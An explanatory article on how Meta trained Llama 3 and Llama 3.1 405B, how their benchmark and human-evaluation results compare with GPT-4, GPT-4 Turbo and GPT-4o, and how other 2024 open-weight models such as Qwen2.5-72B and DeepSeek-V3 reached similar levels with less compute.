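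About 2.7 trillion of the 15.6 trillion training tokens were code, more than the entire Llama 2 training set. Each token also covers more text than before, because Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. This raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so 15.6 trillion of the new tokens hold as much English text as about 19 trillion of the old ones.

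Meta trained the 405B model on most of this text in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Longer sequences take much more compute because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Meta lengthened the sequences to the final 128,000 tokens only near the end of training, in six steps over about 800 billion tokens. In the last phase, called annealing, Meta reduced the size of the weight adjustments to zero while increasing the share of its best data in the training mix.

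Annealing can also inflate test scores. When Meta tried adding the training questions from GSM8K and MATH to the annealing data, the 8B model's scores on held-out questions rose by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH, while the 405B model's scores hardly changed. Meta says it left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for the models it released.

### A conventional design

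The 405B model is a dense transformer with 126 layers that represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers. Meta changed little from Llama 2 apart from the vocabulary. One change reduces the memory that attention uses when the model is running, and another stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same training sequence.

Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts design like Mixtral's because it expected training to be more stable. A failure weeks into a run of this size would have wasted a great deal of computation. Meta reports few sudden jumps in the loss and none that required intervention. The drawback for users is that the 405B model does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as Mixtral 8x22B.

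Meta credits its gains over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. The architecture changed so little that it can hardly be the main cause. The effects of data and scale are harder to separate because Meta increased both at once. Meta caught up with GPT-4 using a conventional design and a very large budget, although DeepSeek-V3 later reached that level with far less compute.

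### Sixteen thousand chips

An H100 chip can hold only about a tenth of the 405B model's weights. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because the software also stores intermediate results and a running record of how each weight has been changing. In the main phase, Meta therefore split each copy of the model across 128 chips, in 16 groups of eight. Each group handled a different block of layers, and its eight chips shared each layer's calculations. With 16,384 chips, Meta could run 128 copies at once on different text and combine their results after every step of about 16 million tokens. The chips averaged 41% of their theoretical top speed, partly because they spent time exchanging data.

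All the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single broken chip can halt the whole run. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned for jobs such as software updates. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The paper's table attributes 268 to the H100 GPUs and their memory, which is 64% of the unexpected interruptions, though the text gives 58.7%.

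Software handled nearly all of these failures. It saved the state of the model regularly, found the faulty part and restarted the run from the last saved copy. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Midday heat slowed the chips by 1% to 2%. When thousands of chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw could change suddenly by tens of megawatts.

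### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Meta put Llama 3.1 through six rounds of further training, each with roughly the same steps:

1. **Comparisons.** People talked to the models, saw two answers at each turn, and recorded which was better and by how much. They could also edit the better answer to improve it further.
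2. **Reward model.** Meta trained a separate model on these judgments to predict how highly people would rate an answer.
3. **Rejection sampling.** The latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one with the highest predicted rating.
4. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Meta trained the model to reproduce the selected answers, along with other examples.
5. **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Meta trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the one people had preferred.

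In its standard form, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

π(*y*) is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this step, *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* is the rejected one. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, which Meta set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. That can happen even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses more, so Meta added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable.

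In April, Meta listed a second preference method for the first Llama 3 models, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them. By July, Meta had settled on DPO, which took less compute than PPO on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

Language models generated the vast majority of the supervised fine-tuning examples, according to Meta's July announcement. The 8B and 70B models improved markedly when Meta trained them on answers from a larger model. The 405B model had no stronger Llama to learn from. Training it on code it had generated did not help and sometimes made it worse, because the data included its mistakes.

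To create training data for programming, Meta had the model write a problem, a solution and tests, then ran the code. If the code failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again, keeping only the dialogues whose final code passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The process produced roughly a million dialogues, out of more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For mathematics, Meta had the model write several step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept those with the correct final answer.

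## How did Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B score against GPT-4?

In April 2024, Chatbot Arena users liked Llama 3 70B's answers about as much as GPT-4 Turbo's, though Llama did worse on demanding prompts. Three months later, Llama 3.1 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on most of Meta's benchmarks and tied with it in Meta's human evaluation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest large model at the time, scored about the same as 405B on the benchmarks, but Meta's annotators preferred GPT-4o's answers.

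### Llama 3 70B in April 2024

Meta released Llama 3 70B on 18 April without claiming that it matched GPT-4. Meta had people compare the model's answers with those of Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5 on 1,800 prompts it had put together, covering 12 uses such as coding, summarising and asking for advice. It kept the prompts from its own modelling teams so that they could not tune the model to them. Meta reported strong results against models "of comparable size", but did not include GPT-4. The base model scored 79.5% on MMLU, according to Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3-8B*, about seven points below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for the original GPT-4.

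Arena users ranked the model higher than one would expect from those numbers. A day after the release, Virtualization Review (2024) reported that the model had entered the ranking tied for fifth place. By early May it had more than 50,000 votes and was near the top of the ranking for English prompts. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined the model's contests with five leading models. The table leaves out ties and repeated prompts.

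| Opponent | Votes | Llama 3 70B's share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 307 | 52.1% | ±5.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1,171 | 51.6% | ±2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1,437 | 49.5% | ±2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | 779 | 49.0% | ±3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | 1,287 | 47.7% | ±2.7 |

The last column comes from the formula that Meta uses for its benchmark scores,

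$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

where *S* is the share of votes (or of correct answers) and *N* is the number of votes (or questions). If someone repeated the test many times with new voters, an interval this wide would contain the true share about 95% of the time. All five intervals include 50%, so these votes do not show that Llama 3 70B was better or worse than any of the five. Even its weakest result, against the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, corresponds to a gap of only 16 Arena points.

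LMSYS checked whether a few people or prompts had skewed the result. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them had little effect on the win rates. Giving every voter equal weight, however often they had voted, changed Llama's win rate against all opponents from 54.1% to 54.3%.

The kind of prompt mattered much more. Llama 3 70B did best on brainstorming and writing, and it won about 60% of contests on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel. It did worst on closed questions, including mathematics and translation. LMSYS graded the prompts from 1,000 contests between Llama and the three top-ranked models, using Li and colleagues' 0-to-7 scale of demanding features. Llama's win rate fell from 50% or more on the least demanding prompts to about 40% on the most demanding, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points. Only around 27% of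 Arena prompts counted as hard.

Later in May, LMSYS added a separate ranking for hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B there, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, had been about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but dropped sharply on the hard ones. Its base model scored 66.6% on MMLU, 20 points below GPT-4. An Arena tie with the original GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of equal ability.

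### Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses "Llama 3" for both the April and the July models, but every Llama 3 score it reports is for the July versions. The main results, given in per cent, also cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 83.6 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
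| MMLU, step-by-step reasoning | 86.0 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MBPP, stricter version | 86.0 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 94.8 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
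| GPQA | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 84.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Nexus (calling software functions) | 56.7 | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.7 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 90.5 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| InfiniteBench (questions on novels) | 78.2 | 83.4 | 72.1 | 82.5 | – |
| Multi-needle (finding facts planted in a long text) | 97.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
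| MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages) | 86.9 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

The 405B model beats GPT-4 Turbo on 14 of the 16 rows, ties on QuALITY and loses on the multi-needle test. Its biggest leads, between 8 and 12 points, are on InfiniteBench, GPQA, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Nexus. It beats GPT-4o on nine rows, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 15 rows with a Claude score. Llama 3.1 70B has about a sixth as many parameters as the 405B model and still beats GPT-4 Turbo on ten rows, but it is 6 points behind on HumanEval.

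Meta ran many of the rivals' tests itself, compared its results with the published scores and used whichever was higher, a rule that favours the rivals. But Meta also chose which tests to put in the main table. It left out API-Bench, a third test of calling software functions, on which 405B scored 35.3%, GPT-4o 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0%. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 22.5% on it, less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.3%, so the test may measure something narrower than general ability. GPT-4 Turbo also beat 405B on the ordinary version of MBPP, 80.2% to 78.8%. Some scores may also be too high because the training data contained test questions.

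### Which differences are larger than chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions, and a different sample would give a different score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimates this uncertainty with the formula above. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the margin of error is 4.8 points for 405B and 5.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its margin is about half a point.

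To judge the difference between two models, their margins have to be combined. For margins *m*₁ and *m*₂, chance could produce a difference of up to about

$$\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

This limit is 7.1 points on HumanEval, where 405B leads GPT-4 Turbo by 2.4 points, or four problems, so the lead means little. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the limit is 1.8 points and 405B leads by 9.3. Its 9.7-point lead on GPQA, which has 448 questions, also exceeds the limit of about 6.5 points.

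| Opponent | 405B ahead | 405B behind | Too close to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | 9 tests | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Llama 3.1 405B clearly leads GPT-4 Turbo on nine tests: both versions of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, Nexus, InfiniteBench and MGSM. Its leads on IFEval and the stricter version of MBPP are about as large as chance could produce, so the table lists them as too close to tell. Its one loss, on multi-needle, is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and the formula gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, however few questions the test has.

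405B has a solid lead over GPT-4o only on BFCL, and it is behind on MATH, multi-needle and MMLU with five examples. *The State of the Art Is Open*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that 405B outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by some measures. The raw scores support this, but several of those leads are differences of only a few questions. For instance, Meta's stated margins imply that the QuALITY test had only 21 questions. 405B and GPT-4 Turbo each got 20 right, and GPT-4o got 19.

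These calculations are approximate. Two models that answer the same questions tend to miss the same ones, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than the combined margin suggests. But the margin covers only the choice of questions, and Meta notes that the real variation is larger. On MMLU, how the models are prompted affects the gap more than the choice of questions does. GPT-4o leads 405B by 1.8 points when the models are given five examples and by 0.1 points when they reason step by step.

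### Exams

Meta also gave the models exams designed for people, leaving out questions with images. It published results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Exam | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (admission to US law schools) | 74.2% | 81.1% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| SAT reading (admission to US colleges) | 71.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% | 85.1% |
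| SAT mathematics | 91.9% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Advanced Placement, average of all subjects | 87.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| GRE quantitative (admission to graduate schools, out of 170) | 158 | 162 | 166 | 164 |
| GRE verbal (out of 170) | 166 | 166 | 167 | 167 |

Meta describes 405B as very similar to the two closed models. This holds for the Advanced Placement average and the LSAT, where the differences are within the margin of error. The main exception is SAT reading, where 405B trails GPT-4o by 7.3 points, more than the combined margin of 5. Results in single subjects are weaker evidence because many of the exams are short. Meta's version of the quantitative section of the GMAT, the business-school test, has only 25 questions. 405B got 24 right, and the two closed models got 23 each.

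### What Meta's annotators preferred

For its human evaluation of 405B, Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, 60% hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. The prompts covered English, reasoning and coding, as single requests and as conversations of two to eleven turns, plus single requests in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Meta's modelling teams had no access to them. Annotators used a seven-point scale to rate which of two answers was better and by how much. Meta counted a win only if the annotator called an answer "better" or "much better", so a slight preference counted as a tie.

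Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which 405B won, then the percentage on which it lost. The figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, except for the averages, which weight the seven rows equally.

| Type of prompt | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.1 / 23.6 | 22.1 / 24.8 | 28.0 / 20.5 |
| Reasoning | 20.5 / 26.0 | 16.8 / 30.1 | 18.9 / 26.4 |
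| Coding | 28.0 / 24.2 | 22.0 / 28.0 | 22.4 / 28.5 |
| Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese | 19.7 / 31.1 | 17.4 / 34.7 | 28.0 / 24.3 |
| English conversation | 18.0 / 15.8 | 15.4 / 23.6 | 26.0 / 16.0 |
| Reasoning conversation | 25.0 / 18.0 | 16.0 / 27.4 | 24.0 / 27.4 |
| Coding conversation | 30.4 / 21.0 | 18.2 / 38.2 | 20.8 / 30.8 |
| Average | 23.7 / 22.8 | 18.3 / 29.5 | 24.0 / 24.8 |

Meta concludes that Llama 3.1 405B is roughly on par with GPT-4 Turbo, and the average scores support this. Most differences between the two models are within the margin of error. The 405B model won more often in reasoning and coding conversations and lost more often in the three non-English languages tested.

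The result for those languages contradicts the benchmarks. The 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 5.7 points on MGSM and by 3 points on a version of MMLU that Meta machine-translated into seven languages. Both tests check only whether an answer is correct, so a model can get the arithmetic right in Hindi and still write Hindi that people dislike.

GPT-4o won more often than Llama 3.1 405B in all seven categories of Meta's comparison, and more than twice as often in coding conversations. Meta's description of these results as mixed, with "some wins and some losses", is therefore generous. Meta calls the two models equal only on single English prompts. The results against Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more mixed, since 405B beat it in English but lost in reasoning and coding.

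In a separate test, Meta compared 405B with GPT-4o on 2,000 requests that involved running code. Annotators preferred 405B for plain code and for drawing charts, and GPT-4o for working with uploaded files.

Meta built the model and ran these comparisons itself, and it does not report how many of the 7,000 prompts fell into each category. It also found that tone, structure and length strongly influenced the annotators. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own losses, though, so the reported loss to GPT-4o is more convincing than the tie with GPT-4 Turbo.

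### Results from outside Meta

In its first Arena ranking, 405B tied for third place with a version of Google's Gemini, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shared first place, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second. On English prompts, 405B was level with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth, alongside Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4.

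Few people expected GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, to share first place. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argues that the Arena rewards an appealing style and a willingness to answer, and cannot show which model handles the hardest tasks. The article also quotes a lead on Meta's Llama alignment team, who had not expected the April model to rank so high. He thought the votes were a good guide to tone and simple prompts but not to complex reasoning or coding. Style does not seem to explain 405B's high rank. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted the ratings for answer length and formatting in August, 405B rose substantially and GPT-4o mini fell.

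Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, ran a private evaluation with its own human raters. Interconnects reports that 405B ranked at the top for following instructions but behind other leading models on harder tasks. The results could favor Scale's customers, who may have trained their models to please the same raters.

Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives later scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, 405B and GPT-4o both have 128 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130, and April's Llama 3 70B has 121. Epoch AI ranks 405B third among the 67 models it tracked when 405B was released. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 52% of the problems, GPT-4o 51%, 405B 50%, and Llama 3 70B 23%. These results support Meta's claim that 405B was close to the best closed models.

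### Original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

**Original GPT-4.** Because OpenAI's 2023 scores are for a base model, the fairest comparison is with the base version of 405B.

| Test | 405B, base model | Original GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 61.0% | 67.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| DROP (reading a passage and calculating from it) | 84.8% | 80.9% |

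The original GPT-4 scored higher than the Llama 3.1 405B base model on five of the six tests, and its leads on MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande are larger than chance would explain. GPT-4's training data included GSM8K questions, which probably raised its score on that test. On these tests, Meta's base model was close to GPT-4, released 16 months earlier, but slightly weaker.

The chat version of 405B probably outperformed the original GPT-4, reversing the order of the base models. It at least matched GPT-4 Turbo, which Arena users had rated above the original GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, 405B scores 128 and GPT-4 scores 122, although scores shift a little between editions. Since the base models were so close, much of 405B's advantage over the original GPT-4 likely came from the later rounds of training.

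Llama 3.1 405B matched the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It was better at mathematics, graduate-level science and the harder knowledge questions, about equal on short programming problems and in people's overall preferences, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Meta did not compare it with the April 2024 version, which had already been available for three months. Llama 3 70B had its weakest Arena result against the April version, so the 405B model might not match that version.

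Llama 3.1 405B came close to GPT-4o but did not fully match it, even on text alone. The two models scored nearly the same on benchmarks, with GPT-4o slightly ahead on MATH, and Arena users rated them equally on English prompts. But Meta's annotators, who saw mostly hard prompts, chose GPT-4o more often in every category.

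## Which other open-weight models reached GPT-4's level in 2024?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Four other models released in 2024 suggest that reaching GPT-4's level took less compute than that. If every developer had needed about as much as Meta used, only a few very rich companies could have chosen to publish such a model.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2024 | Parameters | Licence |
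|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Cohere (Canada) | 4 April | 104 billion | Non-commercial |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI (France) | 24 July | 123 billion | Research and non-commercial use |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba (China) | September | 72 billion | Alibaba's own |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | December | 671 billion stored, 37 billion active | DeepSeek's own, with excluded uses |

### Command R+

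Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, released Command R+ two weeks before Llama 3. *Introducing Command R+* (Gomez, 2024) describes it as a model for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and the model answers from the retrieved passages.

By 9 April, Command R+ ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, ahead of every other open-weight model and "one of the GPT-4s" (Willison, 2024, *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*). Willison does not say which version of GPT-4 it beat, but the June 2023 version had been the lowest-ranked in December. Ruder (2024), who worked at Cohere, the model's developer, called it the first model close to GPT-4's performance that researchers could download (*Command R+*).

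There is little evidence beyond the Arena, and most of it comes from Cohere. In the company's own human evaluation, Command R+ cited its sources more faithfully than GPT-4 Turbo. It also beat GPT-4 Turbo on two tests of software tool use, which Analytics India Magazine identifies as Microsoft's ToolTalk and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Cohere had designed the model for these tasks, and they are a poor guide to its ability in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

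Ruder himself warns that short Arena conversations often don't reveal advanced abilities, and that a confident but false answer can mislead voters. Command R+ reached the original GPT-4's level in users' votes, but the evidence for any stronger claim is weak.

### Mistral Large 2

Mistral AI published Mistral Large 2 the day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison counted it as the second GPT-4-class open-weight model in two days. The model has less than a third as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

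The Digital Insider compared Mistral Large 2's 84.0% on MMLU with 88.7% for GPT-4o and 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is unfair to Mistral AI because the 84.0% belongs to the pretrained version, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI, while the other two scores match those of finished chat models reasoning step by step. Mistral Large 2 was 1.2 points behind the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 2.4 behind the original GPT-4.

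In Mistral AI's own benchmarks, the model beat Llama 3.1 405B in code and mathematics, and the company claimed it equalled GPT-4o in coding. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *mistralai / mistral-2-large-instruct* repeats the coding claim but adds no independent test. Guillaume Lample of Mistral AI also said the model matched the best ones on three tests of conversation while writing much shorter answers. If so, those scores are more impressive than they look, since graders often reward length.

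Mistral-Large's results are more modest in a report by a rival, Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) includes an unspecified version of the model in nine multilingual tests, and that version beat GPT-4o mini on three.

Mistral AI did not publish the number of training tokens for this model, and Cohere did not publish it for Command R+. The two models' sizes suggest that they used less training compute than Meta's, but size alone cannot confirm this. Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed enough to calculate the training compute for their models.

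### How Qwen2.5-72B came near a model almost six times its size

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, so the usual formula gives

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The next table gives Alibaba's results for the chat models alongside Meta's results for GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent.

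| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 64.8 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 41.4 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 83.1 | 73.8 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 32.1 | 55.5 | 41.6 | – |

Qwen2.5-72B beat the 405B model on seven of the 13 tests in Alibaba's comparison and lost on the other six. It equalled GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval and beat it on the other three tests with scores for both, though two companies ran those tests and may have used different settings.

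Qwen2.5-72B did well partly because Alibaba, like Meta with its smaller models, trained it on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. It was trained on 250 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for Meta's 405B model. But Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter and still did much worse, so the amount of text cannot be the full explanation.

Alibaba trained its previous model, Qwen2-72B, on 7 trillion tokens, less than half as many as Llama 3 70B, yet the base version scored 84.2% on MMLU against Llama's 79.5%. When Alibaba moved to 18 trillion tokens, the MMLU score rose by only 1.9 points and the HumanEval score fell from 64.6% to 59.1%. The MATH score rose much more, from 50.9% to 62.1%, after Alibaba added specialised mathematics data.

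*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists four changes to the pretraining data:

- **Filtering.** Alibaba had its Qwen2 chat models score the quality of training text in several languages. Its earlier filters had been less discriminating.
- **Specialised text.** It added the training data from two sister projects, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder.
- **Synthetic text.** Qwen2-72B and a mathematical version of it wrote new material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Reward models then filtered out the weaker examples.
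- **Mixture.** Alibaba used Qwen2 models to sort text by subject, then cut back on shopping, social media and entertainment pages and increased the share of science, technology and academic writing.

The report does not give the proportions of the final mix or test the four changes separately, so nobody outside Alibaba can tell which mattered most. The figure of 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP also understates the total compute, because it excludes training the older models that filtered and wrote the data.

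After pretraining, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on more than a million examples. For the instruction-following examples, it had language models write instructions and small programs to check whether an answer followed them, and kept the answers that passed. It then ran DPO on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers. The final stage was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training made the better answers in the group more likely.

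Alibaba also compared Qwen2.5-72B with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on a private English test. Qwen led in mathematics, 59.7 to 52.4, and in coding, 60.4 to 58.1. GPT-4o led by at most 2.1 points in the other four categories. A developer's private test is weak evidence, and Alibaba interprets its own results generously. It claims that Qwen2.5-72B matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on everything except instruction-following, but its English table also shows Qwen trailing by about a point on knowledge and on comprehension.

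### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, went much further in cutting compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts. Where Mixtral sends each token through two of eight blocks in a layer, DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256, plus one that processes every token. The model stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

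$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Llama 3.1 405B took between 11 and 12 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from active parameters, because Llama has 405 billion, 10.9 times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, and the two training sets are about the same size. If Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 is right, DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

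The chip records are consistent with the formula. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek saved money by doing less arithmetic. Its figures imply about 340 trillion useful operations per second on each chip during pretraining, somewhat fewer than Meta's 400 trillion, so faster computation doesn't explain the savings.

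Even that speed was hard to reach with this design, because each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the transfers to run at the same time as computation. It also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, half the usual size.

A router may also send too many tokens to a few experts while the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven routing, but a strong penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

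DeepSeek also compressed the information that attention keeps about earlier text. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the compressed information takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek's report compares the finished model with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. All scores are in per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (2024-05-13) |
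|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 72.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (the 198 hardest-vetted questions) | 49.0 | 51.1 | 59.1 | 49.9 |
| MATH-500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems) | 80.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 33.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 23.8 | 24.5 | 42.0 | 38.8 |
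| FRAMES (questions that draw on several documents) | 69.8 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.1 | 17.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4o on MATH-500 is more than three times the margin of error. Its 9.2-point lead on GPQA Diamond is just inside the margin of error because the test has few questions. In the main comparison in DeepSeek's report, GPT-4o beat V3 only on FRAMES and SimpleQA. DeepSeek links the SimpleQA result to its heavier use of Chinese training text, and on a Chinese version of the test V3 beat GPT-4o, 64.8% to 59.3%. Some of V3's strength in mathematics came from distillation, since DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

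The table also lets readers check Alibaba's results for Qwen2.5-72B against those of a competitor, DeepSeek. The two companies' MMLU-Pro scores for the model are half a point apart, but their LiveCodeBench results differ more. Alibaba found that Qwen2.5-72B led Llama 3.1 405B by nearly 14 points. DeepSeek, which used only problems from August to November 2024, found that it led by 2.7 points with step-by-step reasoning and trailed slightly without it.

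Arena-Hard compares models directly with the original GPT-4 on 500 demanding prompts that Li and colleagues selected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so a score of 50% means the two models are level. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5%, Qwen2.5-72B 81.2%, GPT-4o 80.4% and Llama 3.1 405B 69.3%. Automatic judges tend to reward length and formatting, which may partly explain the order, but all four models scored far above 50%.

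The Decoder (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found DeepSeek-V3 able to compete with the world's most advanced models. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the model as ahead of both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on key benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's licence allowed free use except for military applications, harming minors, generating false information and similar purposes. DeepSeek released a later update under the MIT licence, which has no such exclusions.

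### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek valued the training run at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

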